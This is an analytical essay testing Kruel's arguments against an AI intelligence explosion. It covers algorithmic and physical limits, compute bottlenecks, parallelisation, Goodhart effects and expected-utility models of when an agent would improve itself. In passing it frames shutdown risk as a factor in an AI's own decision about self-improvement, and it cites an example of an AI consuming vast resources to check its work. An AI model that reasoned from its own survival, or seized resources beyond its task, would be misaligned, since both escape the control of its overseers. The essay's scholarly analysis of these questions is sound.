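In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that computes the Fourier transform of n samples in about n (log n)^(1−ε) operations, where ε is 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, that formula saves less than a hundred-thousandth of one operation compared with n log n. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing but of no practical value for now, and suggested that the improvement might grow.

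Seven weeks later, on 24 November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of the logarithm can fall to one-half plus an arbitrarily small amount. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the method, which processes many inputs together, uses a polynomial to predict almost all of the results exactly, and then repairs the few exceptions. The exponent falls to about one-half because the degree of the polynomial grows only as the square root of the number of simple operations that make up the transform.

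The same work proved that every method needs at least about n √(log n) steps in the standard model, a linear circuit, where each step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. Earlier proofs of a lower bound needed additional restrictions. For example, a 1973 proof that n log n steps were necessary assumed that no weight was greater than one. The new proof allows any weights, and a computer has checked both the method and the lower bound in Lean.

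So the fast Fourier transform wasn't optimal, but it was close to a limit. Maier points out that at a million samples, even a perfect implementation of the new method could be at most four to five times as fast, before constant factors. A self-improving AI that depended on Fourier transforms could gain little more by finding faster general methods, however intelligent it was. It would have to change the problem instead. For example, if only a few frequencies are strong, some methods can find them without calculating the rest. The limit also applies only to arithmetic steps, not to the time a computer spends moving data, which often matters more.

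Experts had been wrong about multiplication too. OpenAI's October release included a way to multiply n-digit binary numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) notes that most of the other surprising results in the release were already expected to be true, but specialists widely believed this one was false. Harvey, who had helped discover the previous best method, judged the new result plausible and the improvement enormous by the standards of the field, although ε, which sets the size of the saving, was only 2⁻¹⁸² at first.

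For matrix multiplication, many experts made the opposite mistake. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. An n × n matrix has n² entries, and a long-standing conjecture held that multiplying two of them takes barely more than n² steps. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that OpenAI's November proof rules this out by showing that the fewest steps possible grows as n^(9/4). When n is 10,000, n^(9/4) is ten times n².

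These cases weaken any argument that a method must be near its limit because clever people have failed to improve it for decades. They also weaken the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine will always find a much better one. Experts placed the limit too high for the Fourier transform and too low for matrix multiplication, and only a proof could settle either question.

### Choosing where to search

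Speed doesn't help if the answer lies outside the part of the space being searched. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects many internet connections. Some of its most common standards depend on "seed" numbers that the US National Security Agency supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds for the ECDSA curves came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase. Each seed is 160 bits long, which allows about 10⁴⁸ possibilities, and a search through likely phrases covers very few of them. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from a computer's clock time, which makes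 a deliberate weakness much less plausible. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

If such a clock counts in seconds, a year contains only about 32 million starting times (roughly 2²⁵), and an ordinary computer can try them all quickly. With a thousand times as much computing power, people could have tested a thousand times as many phrases and would still have found nothing.

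This is a good example of intelligence saving resources, which Kruel's premise about resources tends not to account for. But it is only one success, and successes get more publicity than failed guesses. The correct idea was also simple enough for a person to think of. The case shows how much a better choice of search space can help, but not how often a more intelligent searcher will make one.

### Chaotic systems

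Prediction has limits of a different kind. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. If an error doubles every T days, a forecast remains useful for about

T × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error) days

If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as accurately adds only about 20 days to the forecast. As with exhaustive search, multiplying the effort by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the result.

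Weather may be even harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. In a standard theory of turbulence, a disturbance half as wide develops in about 63% of the time. Suppose that measuring the largest features adds five days to a forecast. Measuring features half that size then adds 3.1 days, the next halving adds 2 days, and so on. Even with infinitely many halvings, the total is only 5 / (1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

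Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, until the forecasts fitted the weather that followed. This cut the average error ten days ahead by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

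Nobody could have made those forecasts in advance, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so some of the adjustments had corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. Selz and Craig (2023) had also found that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, a failure that would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit may be too low, but the experiment is weak evidence that there is no limit.

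A forecaster that can't predict the day of a storm can still estimate how likely storms are that month. Greater intelligence could improve such estimates and make better use of existing measurements, but it can't recover details of the starting conditions that nobody measured.

### Physical limits on computation

Physics also limits how much computing a given amount of energy can support. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

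k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

A computer that captured all the Sun's power for the next five billion years, and erased only one bit for each candidate it tried, could try about 2²¹⁴ candidates at room temperature. That is enough to try every combination of 214 yes-or-no choices, but the model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 10 trillion such choices. Cooling the computer to three degrees above absolute zero would add fewer than seven choices to the 214.

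In principle, a computer can avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing anything, but its speed is also limited. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, that would allow about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A computer with the mass of the Sun, running at this limit for five billion years, could try every combination of about 326 yes-or-no choices.

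The speed of light limits large machines as well. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, so a computer that size could coordinate all its parts only a few dozen times a second. Each part could work much faster on its own, but a larger mind would not be faster in every respect.

Present technology is far from all of these limits. Suppose a chip performs ten trillion operations per joule and erases 1,000 bits per operation. Landauer's limit would allow about 35,000 times as many operations with the same energy. There is also no sign that physics puts a ceiling near human intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses 50 million times as much.

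## Discoveries that depend on experiments, computing power and time

A self-improving AI could run short of resources such as experimental results, chips and time long before it approached a physical limit. Kruel's second premise is that finding the next improvement depends mostly on such resources and on luck, rather than on intelligence.

### Luck and the Babylonian mathematician

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel argued that intelligence and evolution both rely on "dumb luck" for anything really new. In the searchlight comparison, nobody knows in advance where the next discovery lies or how bright a light it would take to reach it. Kruel granted that intelligence has advantages over evolution. It can plan ahead, run experiments and copy other designers' solutions. It can also jump from one good design to another when everything in between is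 worse, which evolution can't do because each step has to be useful.

Kruel gave flight as one example, arguing that aircraft have never been strongly superior to birds. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight and snatch prey from a mountainside. Another example was altruism, which evolution produced although it benefits others and harms the individual. He also thought Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had made physics ready for new ones, and that noise in the human brain may help people find things they weren't looking for.

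These examples are weak. Several commenters pointed out that size alone puts large flying machines at a disadvantage. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of its muscles only fourfold. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution also never produced anything like a Moon rocket.

Kruel's best example is a Babylonian mathematician who thinks a million times faster than normal. Kruel doubted that the mathematician would discover place-value notation within a few days, or quantum physics even after absorbing all the knowledge of the time. In place-value notation, a digit's value depends on its position, so the 3 in 300 is worth more than the 3 in 30. One reader replied that a day at that speed amounts to more than 2,000 years of thought, which should be plenty. The Babylonians did in fact invent a base-60 place-value notation about 4,000 years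 ago.

Quantum physics is a much better example of a discovery that depended on experiments. Physicists developed it to explain measurements of the light given off by hot objects and by atoms, and the Babylonians didn't have the instruments to make them. Thinking faster would also make the wait for results feel longer. To someone thinking a million times as fast as a human, a one-hour experiment would seem to last 114 years.

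### How thought saves experiments

Kruel published an earlier version of the argument in *The structure of exploration and exploitation*. A commenter there replied that many search methods beat moving to the best nearby design, and that even if the brain's noise is useful, it is unlikely to be the best kind of noise. A machine can add as much randomness to its search as is helpful. Another commenter, on the later essay, observed that innovations are more common where scientists are more numerous, cleverer and in closer contact. That would be hard to explain if discovery were mostly luck.

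Suppose that one of 1,000 components in a machine is faulty. Someone who tests them one at a time may need 999 tests. If components can be tested in groups, a cleverer experimenter can find the fault in ten tests by testing half of them, then half of those that might still be faulty, and so on. A better instrument that could distinguish 32 results per test, instead of two, might reduce this to two tests, because 32 × 32 is 1,024.

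But even the best-designed set of nine yes-or-no tests can't always pick out one component in 1,000, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results. Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments, but can't reduce it to zero unless the answer already follows from known facts.

Recognising good ideas before testing them seems able to save AI researchers a lot of computing power. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, many researchers expected AI to find it harder to come up with good ideas than to carry them out. Two thought that producing ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard. Another described a "long tail", in which most ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal. Somebody who can recognise those few in advance avoids spending computing power on the rest. According to Chan, Winter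 and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work.

So intelligence and experiments can partly replace each other, and Kruel's contrast between thought and luck is too sharp. To test his premise, we need to know how far each can replace the other.

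### Hanson's many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in a long debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky above 10 per cent.

Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements by many users and builders. Large, widely useful innovations are rare and usually need many small ones to support them. Since intelligence covers almost every mental task, he expected better AI to come mainly from more knowledge and computing power, with only minor help from new insights into the basic design of minds. He saw no evidence that powerful insights lie so close together that each would make an AI able enough to find the next. A chain of 20 such insights, each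 doubling the AI's abilities, would improve it about a millionfold.

He also looked at the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the three times when the growth of human capacities suddenly sped up. In his view, all three happened mainly because people found better ways to share innovations. Yudkowsky answered that economists have tested their models only on human beings, and that correcting the known flaws in human reasoning would be enough to improve on people. Hanson replied that knowing about a flaw doesn't make it easy to fix.

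The history of AI since then supports Hanson's view that knowledge is important, because language models acquired most of their general abilities from vast amounts of human writing. However, producing many small innovations no longer requires many organisations. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. They could make many small improvements to AI software, but would still lack the variety of outside users that Hanson considered important.

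Hanson's view is also compatible with fast growth. In one of his models, machine intelligence leads the world economy to double within months. He gives a reason to expect self-improvement to be spread across many companies, with no project far ahead, but not to expect it to stop.

### When thought can't replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a company wants to do a certain amount of research as cheaply as possible, and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. The company will then use σ per cent more computing power per researcher. If σ is 0, it changes nothing, because it needs the two in fixed proportions. The larger σ is, the more it replaces researchers with computing power.

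A standard formula for research output, Y, from experiments, K, and thought, L, is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

We set K, L and Y to 1 today, then increase thought (L) while the number of experiments (K) stays the same. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and output approaches a cap of 2^(−1/ρ). When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and output has no cap.

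| σ | 10× thought | 1,000× thought | 1,000,000× thought | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

This gives Kruel's premise an exact meaning. Resources other than intelligence cap the rate of discovery if and only if σ is below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from other parts of the economy would cap the speedup at between about 2 and 100 times. An estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, so even unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold.

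Such figures are poor evidence about AI research. Forethought points out that they come from situations where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by perhaps a factor of two, while self-improving AI could change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods σ seems to be closer to 1, perhaps because people invent new methods that make better use of whatever has become plentiful. Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1 in AI research, and that the cap would therefore matter little in the early stages. But the table suggests it could matter fairly soon, since with 1,000 times as much thought, output is already three times as high at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

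Even a hard cap on the speed of research would not limit the level that AI can reach. In the idea-production equation with λ = 1 and β = 1, a constant amount of research adds a constant amount to efficiency each month. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency would take six months at today's pace. If AI immediately raised research to a cap of 32 times the present amount, that doubling would take six days. Progress would then continue, but each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The tenth would take eight years, and all ten would take 16 years, compared with 511 years without the speed-up.

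The cap may also rise. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* argues that the formula describes a single period, so it leaves out how earlier discoveries make the same computers more productive. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Doubling both inputs doubles output at any value of σ. In that case there is no fixed cap, and the threshold for acceleration is again r > 1. A shortage of computing power therefore holds back self-improvement mainly if useful experiments don't need less computing power as algorithms improve.

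### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of computing power used for research. They then examined how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

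Their estimates depend on what counts as the second input:

- **Raw computing power.** Here σ is 2.58, so thought replaces computing power easily and there is no cap.
- **Experiments near the scale of the largest models.** Here σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra thought adds nothing without more experiments.

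Both results come from the same history. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power even as it became much cheaper relative to wages, which means they were using it to replace something else. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a single experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share on something that has become more expensive suggests that companies find it hard to replace.

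The choice between them matters a great deal for self-improvement. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates if r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1 and both inputs are equally important, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this last condition fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off explosive progress.

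Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because a fixed ratio also fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so the data contain almost no information about what happens when that number changes. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of computing power is calculated another way. That is just below the threshold of 1, though the difference is within the margin of error.

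Forethought offers a different argument against the second estimate. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of large experiments anyone could run fell sharply. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence that σ isn't 0. It is weaker evidence about a future with a fixed number of chips, because algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

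The answer depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. A fixed number of chips would slow self-improvement but still allow it to accelerate if researchers can keep shrinking their experiments. Otherwise, the shortage of chips would cap the speed of research, and growth would fade as it does in the 16-year example. In May 2025, Forethought estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite this bottleneck, a single year of software improvements alone would soon be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

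Human labour could set a similar cap. If AI can do all but a few of the tasks in AI research, and nothing can replace those few, progress eventually depends on how fast people do them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this possibility in detail. The cap lasts only until AI can do those tasks too. Chan and colleagues conclude that fast enough automation could in principle overcome it, but add that there are no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

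### Work that can't run in parallel

Some work has to happen in order, even with unlimited researchers and experiments. The idea-production equation doesn't account for this. With λ = 0.7 in the equation, about 19,000 times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast, and adding more researchers can increase the speed without limit.

Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. His example is a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell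 calls such tools "parallelization technology". The amount of research that counts is then the smaller of the amount available and the amount that can be used at the same time with these tools.

AI research faces two separate obstacles. First, some computations can't start until earlier ones finish. A company with more chips can train more models side by side, but four three-month training runs still take a year if each depends on the results of the one before. This is one reason to expect a minimum generation time. Second, researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. AI systems doing research should find this easier than people do, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records instantly. Trammell expects coordination to improve a lot when machines take over, but after that, improving it further would itself be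 a research problem.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. To compare them, suppose the amount of research a project can use at once grows as A^θ, where A is algorithmic efficiency. The growth exponent then falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 + λθ − β. The table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so r = 1.25.

| Ability to use researchers in parallel | θ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
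| Keeps up with the number of AI researchers | 1 | 0.87 | Explosion, as in the standard model |
| Falls somewhat behind | 0.9 | 0.93 | Slower explosion |
| Grows just fast enough for exponential growth | 0.8 | 1 | Faster growth than before automation, but no acceleration |

With θ at 0.5, each doubling would take 1.23 times as long as the last, as it would if r were well below 1. In this model, r must therefore be above 1 for acceleration, but that is no longer enough.

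Nobody knows the value of θ. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. In his view, the tools for dividing up work have usually improved fast enough in the past, but they may not keep up if the number of AI researchers grows extremely quickly. The limit doesn't stop self-improvement in any of these cases, but at worst it turns acceleration into steady or slowing growth.

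Some delays may also shrink. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, but that developers can keep improving an existing model without repeating the whole process, and that more efficient training reaches a given ability sooner. They found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

### Feedback from real use

Kruel also argued that a mind has to learn most skills from its surroundings, which respond slowly. His example was a human mind copied into a computer, which could not become charming overnight because it would have to practise on people and wait for them to react. To show how little machines could learn by themselves, he asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero did so within hours and beat the best existing chess program. But chess is a special case, because a program can use the rules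 to determine who has won and can play itself millions of times.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most valuable skills aren't like this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre can only aim at the tests available there, so its scores may keep rising without it getting better at the work the tests are supposed to represent. Reed cites a popular programming benchmark on which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

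Reed argues that a learning method that needs less data wouldn't solve the problem, because many tasks have no data to begin with. A model can learn to program by predicting the many programs on the internet, but for tasks like negotiating or running a company, the internet mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Simulations have a similar problem, because whoever builds one must already know how the real thing behaves. Some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody can look up whether customers will like a new product, because many of them haven't formed an opinion yet.

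Reed is right that an AI can't learn facts of this kind by thinking alone, but it is less clear how many of them it would need. People often do reasonably well at their first negotiation, using what they have learned from other situations. An AI that learned as efficiently might need only a short period of practice in the real world. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, but developers can use games, programs and scientific records that the model has never seen. These would test its ability to learn fairly, even if they provided little information about customers.

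A shortage of real-world practice would mostly affect abilities outside AI research. An AI can quickly test changes to its own software, but Chan and colleagues note that biology may need slower and more expensive feedback from the world. The shortage therefore needn't stop or even slow the loop in which AI improves AI software. It could delay the point at which the resulting systems are far better than people at everything else, and Reed expects a delay rather than a permanent limit. The delay would be longest for a project that tried to improve in isolation, because an AI company that already sells its systems to hospitals, factories and shops can collect feedback from all of them at once.

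## When an expected-utility maximiser would choose to improve itself

A self-improving AI that could get all the chips, experiments and practice it needed might still have a better use for them. Kruel's third premise is that a rational agent improves itself only while that is the best use of its resources. This is true by definition for an expected-utility maximiser, so the important question is how often another use would have higher expected utility.

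### Kruel's three questions

Kruel thought that a rational AI would ask three questions before each step:

1. Would the next gain in intelligence help it achieve its goal at all?
2. Would the same resources give it more power if it spent them on something else, such as better sensors?
3. Would they do more good if it spent them on the goal directly, using the abilities it already has?

People who expect AI to improve itself often argue only that self-improvement would be useful. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. That may be true, but the page doesn't compare the gain with the resources required. Yudkowsky did make the comparison in 2013, when he described a rational agent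 as one that considers several ways to improve its position and invests where it expects the highest returns. He and Kruel therefore agree on how the agent should decide, but not on which investment would have the highest returns.

The same trade-off applies to thinking. More thought can improve a decision, but it takes time and energy, so a rational agent has to know when to stop thinking and act. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) credits Good with including the cost of reasoning in the choice of action as early as 1952. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) split the value of a computation into the benefit of knowing more about the problem and the cost of getting the answer, such as delay. In an emergency, a rough answer now may help a doctor more than a complete analysis that arrives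 too late.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a general rule in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the value of a computation is

expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

and the agent should stop and act when no computation has a positive value. Suppose that a medical program would currently choose the right treatment 80 per cent of the time. Another minute of analysis would raise this to 88 per cent, but the delay would do as much harm as losing three percentage points. That minute is worth five points, so the program should take it. If a second minute would add only two points and do the same harm, the program should stop.

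*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents that operate software through its on-screen controls. Such an agent has to weigh the resources it would use to run a tool or gather evidence, as well as those it would use to reason.

Self-improvement resembles a very long computation, because it is valuable only for what it lets the agent do afterwards. Kruel's questions then reduce to one comparison. The agent should improve itself if

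EU(improve, then pursue the goal) > EU(best other use of the same resources)

### A model with a budget

Suppose an agent has a budget of B units, which might be money, energy or hours of computing. It spends s units on improving itself and the rest on its goal, and its output is

output = (1 + s)^θ × (B − s)

The 1 stands for what people have already invested in developing the agent, so B = 100 means that the agent's budget is 100 times that investment. The exponent θ (theta) measures the returns to improvement. Doubling the total investment makes each remaining unit of the budget 41 per cent more productive if θ is 0.5, 7 per cent if θ is 0.1, and 0.7 per cent if θ is 0.01. Returns diminish whenever θ is below 1, but productivity has no ceiling.

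A little more spending on improvement raises productivity at a proportional rate of θ/(1 + s) and reduces the remaining budget at a proportional rate of 1/(B − s). Output is highest where these are equal, which gives

s = (θB − 1) / (1 + θ)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number.

| Budget | θ | Best spending on improvement | Productivity afterwards | Output compared with no improvement |
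|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 33 | 5.8× | 3.9× |
| 100 | 0.1 | 8 | 1.25× | 1.15× |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3,333 | 58× | 38× |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 908 | 2.0× | 1.8× |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98 | 1.05× | 1.04× |

The agent improves itself only if θ is greater than 1/B. An AI that cost $1 billion to develop and controls $100 billion would decline to improve itself only if θ were 0.01 or less. If it controlled $10 trillion, θ would have to be 0.0001 or less. In this model, returns must diminish more sharply for a richer agent to decline, because an improvement makes every unit it spends afterwards more productive.

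This counts against the idea that a rational AI would never start improving itself. But the table also shows that an agent can choose to improve itself and gain little. With a budget of 10,000 and θ at 0.01, it ends up 5 per cent more productive. At θ = 0.1, becoming 1,000 times as productive would take 10³⁰ times the original investment. So the model gives some support to Kruel's claim that self-improvement would end at a low level, if returns are as weak as his first premise suggests.

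A good alternative investment can reduce the agent's spending on self-improvement without eliminating it. Suppose the agent can also buy sensors, and that spending y on them multiplies its output by (1 + y)^0.5. With B = 100 and θ = 0.1, sensors are a much better investment than intelligence, and the agent spends about 31 units on them. It still spends 5 on improving itself, compared with 8 when it couldn't buy sensors, and the value of θ below which it spends nothing on self-improvement rises only from 0.01 to about 0.015. It keeps investing in intelligence because returns to sensors diminish too, and a cleverer agent makes better use of them. If sensors and intelligence were two ways of doing the same job, the agent might spend only on the better one.

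In the model, the agent can also buy any amount of improvement, whereas a new training run may have a large minimum cost. With B = 100 and θ = 0.1, the agent would turn down an improvement that cost 30 units, because its output would fall from 100 to 98.7. But the model leaves out the feedback in recursive self-improvement. If an improved agent is better at making further improvements, or can earn a larger budget, it should spend more on improvement than the table suggests.

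### Deadlines and limited goals

A deadline works like a small budget. Suppose that an improvement takes d days, during which the agent does no other work, and afterwards multiplies its daily output by g. With T days left, improving is worthwhile if g × (T − d) is greater than T, or equivalently, if

T > d × g / (g − 1)

An improvement that takes 30 days and doubles an agent's output is worth making if the agent has more than 60 days. If it raises output by only 10 per cent, the agent needs more than 330 days. Even an agent with no deadline should refuse the 10 per cent improvement if its chance of being switched off is higher than about 0.3 per cent a day.

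Kruel thought that most machines with simple goals would "just bob up and down as slowly as possible", even if they could become superhumanly intelligent. He counted a machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible among these, but more ability would always help with that goal. His argument is stronger for goals that a machine can finish.

Even a machine that has finished its goal may choose to improve itself. Suppose its utility is 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and it is 99 per cent sure of success. A cleverer version would be 99.9 per cent sure. The improvement adds only 0.009 to its expected utility, but the machine has no other use for its resources, so it improves itself anyway. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives the similar example of an AI told to clean a single room, which might use up a large share of the world's resources by repeatedly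 checking its work.

The limits on time, space and energy that Kruel expected designers to build in can solve this problem if the machine treats them as part of its goal. The paperclip machine would decline the improvement if it took one unit of energy and each unit used reduced the machine's utility by 0.01. It would also decline if the improvement had more than about a 0.9 per cent chance of breaking it. Limited goals therefore make an agent much more sensitive to small losses and risks, but they don't rule out self-improvement by themselves.

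### Estimating the value of a much better mind

So far, the agent has known what an improvement would do. Kruel argued that it couldn't know this for a mind as far above its own as people are above chimpanzees. It wouldn't know where to find such a design, how to recognise the necessary insights, or what resources and time it would need to discover them. It could make such estimates only for small steps, comparable to the difference between an average person and Marilyn vos Savant, a writer famous for an exceptionally high IQ score.

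One reader replied that an agent can always assign probabilities, even when it knows very little. For example, it might give a 50 per cent chance to each of three conditions: the improvement doesn't cost too much, it doesn't take too long, and intelligence is as useful as it seems. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 12.5 per cent. Kruel objected that attaching numbers to informal arguments can be very misleading.

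Both are right. A maximiser always has some expected utility to act on, so ignorance alone doesn't stop it from choosing to improve itself. But if success would add 100 times as much utility as the attempt takes away, the agent should go ahead at any probability of success above 1 per cent. Someone who defends 12.5 per cent with only a guess could probably defend 0.5 per cent the same way, so the decision would depend on the guess.

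However, the agent can often investigate an improvement before attempting it, and this may be worthwhile even when an immediate attempt is not. Suppose a full attempt lowers the agent's utility by 100 units but has a 5 per cent chance of raising it by 1,000. The agent should decline, because it expects to lose 50 units. Now suppose a small trial that lowers utility by 5 units would reveal whether the full attempt will work. The trial has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a net gain of 900, so it is worth (0.05 × 900) − 5 = 40 units. The agent can also revise its estimate as it works. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* describes a program that does this by updating the probability that a theorem is true while it searches for a proof.

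An agent also doesn't need to understand a better mind to measure what it achieves. AlphaZero's developers could count its wins at chess even though they couldn't have chosen its moves themselves. This works only where results are quick and easy to check, so Kruel's objection is much stronger for running a company than for mathematics.

Kruel accepted that an AI could test small steps by experiment. The reader who had suggested assigning probabilities thought that 100 such steps could make it very powerful, but that depends on the size of each step. A hundred gains of 1 per cent multiply ability by 2.7, while the same number of 5 per cent gains multiply it by 131. Kruel answered that many small steps might never add up to a whole level, and that a chimpanzee's brain wouldn't reach human intelligence even if it ran a million times as fast.

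But Kruel defined a level by the gap between apes and people, and evolution crossed that gap in small steps without estimating the value of anything. This took millions of years, and it doesn't show that small steps lead to the next level, but it does show that an agent can reach a level without being able to estimate its value first.

### Proving the benefit first

It is harder to test whether a more intelligent successor will keep pursuing its predecessor's goal, because the successor may behave differently once the test is over. Kruel thought that the AI at each level of intelligence would have to prove that its successor was efficient and that the changes were correct, which would take considerable resources.

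Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine on this principle. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, its surroundings, the cost of each operation and its goal.
2. The proof searcher tries out programs that generate proofs, and gives shorter programs more of the running time, as in Levin search.
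3. It looks for a proof that u(switch to new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching), where u is the machine's expected utility.
4. When it finds a proof, it switches. The new code can replace any part of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

The expected utility of keeping the present code includes the chance of finding something better later. The machine therefore rejects a small gain that would prevent a larger one if waiting has higher expected utility. Schmidhuber called each change "globally optimal" for this reason, but the term means the best choice given the axioms and the searcher, not the best possible mind.

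The design also weakens Kruel's argument about estimation. Schmidhuber pointed out that the proof only has to show which option is better, without calculating the utility of either. For example, if the machine can double the speed of a subroutine with negligible drawbacks, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile.

This caution makes the machine miss good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. A real one would also have to ignore improvements that it couldn't prove with the time and memory available. It might stop improving far short of the best design it could reach.

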